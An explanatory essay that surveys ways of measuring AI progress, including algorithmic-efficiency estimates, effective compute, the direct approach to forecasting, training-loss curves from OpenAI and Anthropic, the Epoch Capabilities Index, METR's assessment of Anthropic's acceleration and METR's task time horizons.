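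In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. For most components, the older version required less than twice as much compute. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including that of replacing an older design called the LSTM, would give a 21.7-fold advantage, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

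They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending both curves to about 10²² FLOP, the size of typical notable training runs in 2023, gave a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else they counted gave about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's advice, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of that total in orders of magnitude.

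This is good evidence that the multiplier grows with scale, but the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of either curve would cause a large error in the multiplier. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain, though, when the researchers varied the gap between the slopes by a quarter in either direction.

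Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, well short of the 44-fold improvement that multiplying the separate gains would give.

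Patel and Han doubt that data quality matters as much in the largest models as in small ones. A small model can store little, so its developers gain a lot by training it only on good text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. They also argue that the main achievement of better designs was making huge training runs possible. A method that stops a run from failing at 10²⁵ FLOP may save no compute at 10¹⁹, so an experiment at the smaller scale would not detect its benefit.

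| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
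| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | recent language models, including later training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

The differences become large when the trend is extended over five years, because 1.57 times a year compounds to a factor of about 10 and ten times a year compounds to a factor of 100,000.

### When one multiplier isn't enough

The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the assumption explicit with a straight line:

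capability = k × log(training compute) + b

If new methods raise only b, the line moves up without changing its slope, and the same multiplier describes the gain at every level of compute. If they raise k, the line gets steeper and the multiplier is larger for a lab with more compute, so a single figure is accurate at only one level of compute.

The choice of reference method can determine whether there is any measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which gives a rate of progress of zero.

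Davidson gives a reason to worry less about this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), using an example with made-up numbers. A lab trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the lab reports a gain of a little over 3. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a smaller model with 2026 methods and the old 10²⁵ FLOP. If 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The bias is modest because the lab compares methods only a year apart. Davidson is guessing that labs calculate their gains this way, since they don't publish the details. His reason also doesn't apply to comparisons with a ten-year-old design, like the one between transformers and LSTMs.

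Several kinds of progress also fit the formula badly:

- **Distillation.** DistilBERT, which learned from a larger "teacher" model, kept 97% of the teacher's ability with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If you leave out the compute that went into the teacher, this looks like a gain of more than 30-fold, but it doesn't help anyone train a better teacher.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and math tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. Developers publish little about how much compute this later training uses, so nobody outside the labs can work out a trend.
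- **Compute spent while answering.** Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving as they spend more compute on a task, even far beyond the most they spent on any one task in training. Such a model performs at different levels depending on how much its user pays for an answer, while the formula gives it one value.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody observes the multiplier directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after counting labor and machinery. The multiplier likewise includes everything training compute doesn't explain, such as good data, luck and errors in the compute estimates. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year while methods were also improving, so data on past models can't cleanly separate their effects.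 Effective compute also can't explain the scores used to calculate it, a circularity it shares with training compute estimated from benchmarks. The useful test is whether it predicts something else, such as performance on new tasks.

### How much faster researchers must work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the formula to infer the speed of research from the speed of progress. The calculation starts from METR's finding, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

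Suppose training compute and better methods had each contributed one unit of the old growth in effective compute. To double that growth from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the old growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

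Better methods come from researchers' work and from the compute they use to test their ideas. Cotra uses an economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, with equal weights:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labor) × √(research compute)

With research compute unchanged, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labor has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After some months of this, Cotra estimates that the boost today is about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold boost that Anthropic staff informally report. By a tenfold boost, Cotra means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

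The weakest assumption is that research compute didn't grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli's version of the formula raises labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. With these weights, tripling the rate through labor alone takes about a sevenfold boost. If research compute grows by the same factor as labor, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to below half.

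*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats Cobb-Douglas as one setting of a more general formula, in which labor and compute can replace each other more or less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes. If they are fairly hard to substitute (an elasticity of substitution of one half, with equal weights), even unlimited labor could only double the rate at which methods improve while research compute stayed the same. AI help for researchers could not then produce a 2.5-fold or threefold rise on its own. The tenfold figure is therefore a reasonable estimate if labor and compute substitute about as easily as Cobb-Douglas assumes, and if Anthropic's research compute followed its old trend, which only Anthropic knows.

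### Whether a brain has a place on the scale

Nobody can currently place a brain on the scale of effective compute. Carlsmith's central figure gives about 10²⁴ FLOP for a person's life up to age 32, but that is an estimate of training compute. Converting it to effective compute would require a multiplier for how well brains learn compared with, say, 2023 methods. To measure that multiplier, someone would have to train larger and larger models with 2023 methods until one matched a person. No one has run that experiment, which is why forecasters want the number. The multiplier would also vary by ability, since models match people at some things, such as recalling facts, long before others.

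Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to find the human position on the scale without using the brain. They objected that nobody can test biological anchors along the way, because the anchors make no predictions about intermediate steps. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, starts from loss. If an expert judge can't tell a long stretch of a model's writing from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the human at that kind of writing. But a model could be that competent without writing like a human, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no person would use. The method therefore estimates an amount of compute that would be enough, and the true requirement could be much lower.

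The link to loss comes from information theory. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds a perfect predictor's equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gains about whether the writer is a machine. Being 90% sure means reaching nine-to-one odds, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. If the excess loss is 0.001, the judge therefore needs about 2.2 / 0.001 = 2,200 tokens. Human judges need more, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number by a "slowdown" factor.

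Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, which relied partly on a poll of Epoch AI's staff, used central guesses of about 53 for the slowdown and about 21,000 tokens for the text, roughly the length of a scientific paper. Fooling a judge for that long requires an excess loss of about 0.006. By the Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's own excess was around 40 times larger, and each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the remaining excess. The requirement is therefore roughly 10³⁴ FLOP with 2023 methods, which happens to be close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch AI then lowered its estimates towards 10²⁵ FLOP, which would turn 10³⁴ into about 3 × 10³¹. After adding trends in spending, chips and methods, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance by 2030.

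*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) reduces the argument to two assumptions: that a system indistinguishable from an expert is competent, and that the scaling laws continue to hold. The first seems fairly safe to me for tasks that consist of producing text, though the slowdown factor is little more than a guess. The argument depends much more on the second, because the calculation extends the Chinchilla formula about ten orders of magnitude beyond the experiments behind it.

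A reader commenting on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's online summary of the idea, objected that people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting the next token, so human-level loss can't indicate human-level reasoning. This partly misses the point, because the method compares text written by a model with text written by people and doesn't require people to predict anything. The reader's other objection is harder to answer. The minimum loss in the Chinchilla formula is a constant that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to one type of model and one collection of text, and it needn't equal the true unpredictability of human writing. The direct approach needs that constant to be accurate to within a few thousandths. If human writing is more predictable than the fitted value by 0.01, the formula implies that a judge could spot the machine in fewer than 21,000 tokens, no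 matter how much compute was used.

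## Whether training loss and benchmark scores show the same progress

The direct approach depends on loss, which has an advantage over most measures of AI progress because people have taken a version of the same test. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for several years of their own models. OpenAI's figures improve much faster from early 2026, while benchmark scores keep improving at close to their earlier pace.

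### How to calculate loss

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Suppose a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is about 0.77. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

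Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss.

Developers measure training loss on the base model, which has finished the first stage of training but hasn't yet been through reinforcement learning. The model must also assign a probability to each token without writing out any reasoning first.

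In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why such a narrow test might matter. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes little space to store. He argues that the other methods developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from training this compressor. Prediction could require understanding because, for example, a model can't reliably predict the last line of a calculation without doing the calculation.

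### People as predictors

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, measured how well a person predicts English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he asked someone to guess a passage one symbol at a time, where each symbol was one of the 26 letters or a space. The person kept guessing each symbol until it was right, then moved on to the next. In one passage of 102 symbols, the person got 79 right on the first guess.

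Shannon converted the number of guesses into bits by imagining that the person had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of guesses each letter took, the twin could rebuild the passage. Most of those numbers are ones, and a list of mostly ones compresses well, so the passage must contain little information per letter. When the person could see the previous 100 letters, the guesses implied between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Someone who found all 27 symbols equally likely would need 4.75 bits.

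The range is wide because the guesses show which letters people thought more likely, but not how much more likely. Thomas Cover and Roger King fixed this in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) by having people bet on the next letter. A winning bet paid 27 times the stake, so players who spread their money evenly over all 27 symbols would always break even, while good predictors would make money. The rate at which their money grew converts exactly into bits. Cover and King estimated about 1.3 bits per letter.

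Shannon's published figures came from a single subject. In 2019 Geng Ren, Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii repeated the guessing experiment online with many people, collected 172,954 guesses and estimated 1.22 bits per character.

To compare this with a model, we have to convert the model's loss to bits per character. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives their Chinchilla model a loss of about 1.94 nats per token, or 2.8 bits. A token of English averages roughly four characters, so Chinchilla had passed people by this measure, needing about 0.7 bits per character, a little over half of what they needed.

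The size of that lead isn't reliable. The people saw at most a few lines of context and had little practice at estimating the probabilities of letters, while a model can use thousands of tokens of context and may have seen the test text during training. Chinchilla also had to predict capitals, punctuation and numbers, which Shannon left out, and the people and models in this comparison did not get the same passages under the same conditions.

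Chinchilla became better than people at predicting text, but however large its lead was, it still fell far short of them at most intellectual work. This supports one reader's objection to the direct approach, that human-level loss can't indicate human-level reasoning.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. The last two columns of the table convert them into more intuitive quantities.

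| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look small given the gap in ability between GPT-3.5 and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics. This is partly because much of any program is easy to predict, and even a weak model gets those tokens right. The improvement is concentrated in the harder tokens.

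The table also shows why it is hard to forecast abilities from loss. In 2023, you could have known that a model would one day reach a loss of 0.76 without knowing that it would do new mathematics. When the data came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI has now made such a prediction for losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though its term "transformative" is vague enough to cover many outcomes.

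In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the evaluation group METR fitted trend lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is roughly seven times faster, though the ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how the lines are fitted. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

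The scaling laws make this more surprising. If compute grows at a steady rate and methods don't change, the curve should flatten over time, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives several reasons to doubt the curve's exact shape. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fits 10% more characters into each token, a model that predicts equally well per character will have about 10% more loss per token. Any progress between those two models would then look smaller than it was, which would flatten the early part of the curve and make the 2026 break look sharper. Mowshowitz wasn't sure whether OpenAI had corrected for this.

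Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape is an artifact of the measurement, partly because developers now train more heavily on code, which is what OpenAI tested. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open models on ordinary web text, on code and on a mixture of other material. Models that did well on one did well on the others, and the choice of text hardly affected the results. This is reassuring, though OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the open developers did.

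### Better research or a delayed release

The most dramatic explanation for the break is that AI systems are now doing much of the research that lowers loss. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers use similar tools. If so, the trend should stay steep or get steeper, because each better model helps build the next.

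gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a duller explanation and argues that it should be the default until someone disproves it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. During that time its researchers kept finding improvements, but had no successful large run in which to use them. Then came a model code-named Spud, in about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the large runs worked again, OpenAI also had a stock of unused computing power to spend on them, so several increases in scale could follow quickly.

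The data before the break fit this account well. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as large as the total drop in METR's slow trend before February 2026. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So the slow trend is mostly one early improvement followed by a long plateau, during which the unusually large GPT-4.5 did better.

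If the improvements were only delayed, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than either trend line. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. That is more than twice the rate of the slow trend line and about a third of the rate of the fast one.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to METR, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test sets, so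 their loss levels are not comparable.

This is roughly what gw's account predicts, since a lab that never stalled has no backlog of improvements to release. The account leaves some of Anthropic's acceleration to be explained by other causes, including AI's help with research. The sevenfold figure is therefore probably a poor estimate of how much faster research is going, and a better estimate will have to wait for OpenAI's next few models. If the stored improvements are running out, the curve should flatten in 2027.

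### Combining benchmarks into one index

Benchmarks measure what people care about more directly than training loss does, but each is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one long series. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share some benchmarks with each of them.

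The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on a single number for the model's capability and two numbers for the benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The S-shaped function σ keeps scores between 0 and 100%. The researchers looked for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

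Capability C and difficulty D affect the scores only through their difference, so the scale needs a fixed point. The index uses WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, and gives it a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same α, it predicts 20% and 41%. The harder test separates the two models much better, which is why the index constantly needs new benchmarks.

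Epoch AI scales its published index so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In a November 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, above the previous best of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

The first 20 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, took about 14 months, or around 18 points a year. The next 24 points, up to Fable 5.2, took 15 months, or about 19 a year. Epoch AI's estimates for a model change by a point or two as new results come in, so a difference this small means little. The sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss is far larger.

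The index does have an earlier break, in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from then on as it had in the two years before. In a later study, Epoch AI looked for the same change in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight constraints.

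One number per model is a simplification. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. People can't be placed on the scale at all, because different tests would put them in very different positions. The WinoGrande paper reports that people get about 94% of its questions right, which would put them at 2.75, slightly above GPT-5. Nearly all of the same people would get nothing right on FrontierMath, which would put them far below GPT-5. Models rank in much the same order on most tests, so a single number works fairly well for them.

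The units have no natural meaning either. A 10-point gain at the bottom of the scale needn't represent the same improvement as one at the top, so whether progress appears to be speeding up depends partly on how the index's designers set the scale. It therefore helps that the index agrees well with time horizons, the length of task a model can finish. In 2025, the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

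### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before comes from a version of this index. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

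Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about 2 but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

When METR included the models of all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration could be well under twofold.

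METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Cotra's calculation of how much faster researchers must be working relies on this guess, which is much less certain than the change in the scores.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions happened and which conclusions relied on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it remained quite unsure.

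*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits the public points on METR's graph, assuming that Anthropic's scores jumped when the company introduced Mythos, a family of larger models. A jump is a one-off gain from a bigger model, while a steeper slope means faster progress that may last, but the two can look alike with only a handful of noisy points. METR ruled out a jump with no change in slope. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits about as well as METR's line. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and more recently reached 2 times the old pace.

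A more damaging objection is that something similar has happened before, without AI doing the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and still being added to, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the ECI one company at a time. The 2024 break came from an acceleration in OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

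If AI research assistants had caused a second speedup, nostalgebraist argues, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as at the start. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace once. The simplest explanation is that both did so when they scaled up reinforcement learning on reasoning, Anthropic a year after OpenAI. In 2024 nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

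This is a good argument, and the redactions make it hard to answer. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But the loss data suggest that the argument isn't a full explanation. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, so more reinforcement learning can't have made Anthropic's loss fall faster in 2026. If METR is right that the loss fell faster, something about Anthropic's pretraining improved as well. The cause could be AI's contribution to research, more compute or a good year, and nostalgebraist's argument about the first speedup would still hold.

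The two accounts also lead to different forecasts. A switch to large-scale reinforcement learning happens once, after which progress should continue at the new pace. If AI is speeding up research, the pace should keep rising.

### Why loss and the indexes disagree

Reinforcement learning explains much of the disagreement between training loss and benchmark scores before 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length. GPT-4.5 is a clearer case. Its base model was better than o3's, yet Epoch AI gives it 137 points, about ten fewer than o3. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised the ECI a great deal but hardly changed the loss.

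It is harder to explain why the index didn't speed up in 2026, when OpenAI's loss was falling quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's own capability index, the MCI, which shows no break either. On 5 December three of the same researchers offered a possible explanation in a short note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

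They propose that models differ in how well the base model predicts a single token, which loss measures, and in how well the model uses many tokens together, for instance by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Improving either raises benchmark scores, because the ECI and MCI let models produce as many tokens as are useful. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly from better base models in 2026, the index could rise steadily throughout.

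WeirdML V2, the test that showed no speedup when reasoning models arrived, fits this idea because it limits a model to five attempts. But the hypothesis requires one source of progress to have slowed down at about the time the other sped up, and by about the right amount. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI moved people and computing power from one to the other. Another possibility is that indexes like the ECI tend to produce straight lines whatever happens, because benchmark developers make harder tests when models improve and AI companies train their models towards the benchmarks that exist.

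Ivanov roughly estimated how much of the progress in open models is not reflected in loss by predicting the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models from their base models' loss and their release dates. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Nobody knows whether the split is the same for the leading closed models.

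### Loss as a speed limit

These disagreements matter in practice because Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes the idea of shared measures, but he has reservations about limiting it. A cap on loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, and would even give companies a reason to do more of it, which brings alignment problems of its own. If Ivanov's figure holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks that halving may still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

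Companies could also spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train, then use them all at once when the cap ended. According to gw, roughly this happened at OpenAI by accident. A model that does not improve for two years and then improves within a few months gives the people monitoring it less time to adapt than one that improves steadily.

A company could also cheat, and Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The first time a Z appears in the test text, the model has given it a probability of zero, so the negative logarithm is infinite, and so is the average. The model would have the worst possible loss, but it could still write excellent software that didn't need the letter.

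## Task length: how it is measured and what it shows

METR's time horizon depends on which tasks a model can finish, and METR expresses it as the time skilled people need for the same tasks. A model could therefore score well despite an unusual limitation, such as never writing the letter Z.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because of problems with ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark designers often pick problems that current models get wrong, which makes people look better relative to models than they would on ordinary work. A score of 60% on one exam also has no fixed relation to 60% on another, so there was no good way to put GPT-2 and a reasoning model like o1 on the same scale.

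Measuring tasks by how long they take people avoids much of this. Most people have a sense of the difference between a one-minute job and an eight-hour job, and the same unit covers both. This measure also requires no conversion between synapses and parameters, since anyone can time a programmer doing the task.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps in a programmer's work that take a few seconds, such as choosing the right file. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, and METR counts each as taking eight hours.

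| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip |

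METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the longer tasks. These professionals had the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. METR's own staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. In total, the paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

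The tasks are self-contained, so the times are how long a capable newcomer takes, such as a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who already knows a project is much faster. On a handful of real issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow worker raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. In a later note for METR on the measure's limits (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that using ordinary averages would make the lengths about 25% longer. METR had no usable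 times for 21 of the original tasks, so researchers estimated them.

### From pass rates to a horizon

METR runs each AI system about eight times on every task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level people reached. It also gives less weight to similar tasks, so that nine crossword puzzles count about as much as three unrelated tasks.

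Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in how often models succeeded. METR therefore fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the same S-shaped function the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and fails. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

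Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Under the formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 48 minutes is a fifth of 4 hours, so 5^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.86. A 16-hour task is four times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds of success are (1/4)^0.86, or about 0.30 to 1, which is a 23% chance.

Another system could have the same 4-hour horizon but a β of 2. Its 80% horizon would be 2 hours, and it would succeed on only about 6% of 16-hour tasks. It would be more dependable than the first system on short tasks and much less likely to complete long ones, but both would appear at the same height on METR's main chart.

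### What a horizon of two hours means

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On METR's scale, the astrophysics work that Kimi K3 did in two hours would be a one- to two-week task.

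A long task, in METR's sense, is work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In an early measurement, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running the same model again therefore helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success.

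### The measurements from 2025 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days) and reached 59 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model's 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes, but 80% horizons across the models grew at almost the same rate.

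The long trend depends on a few early models, which could do only tasks that take seconds. As a check, the researchers left out those tasks and looked only at models from 2023 onward. The doubling time was 191 days, reasonably close to the figure for the whole period. The doubling time for models from 2024 alone was about three months, but there were too few of them to show whether progress had sped up.

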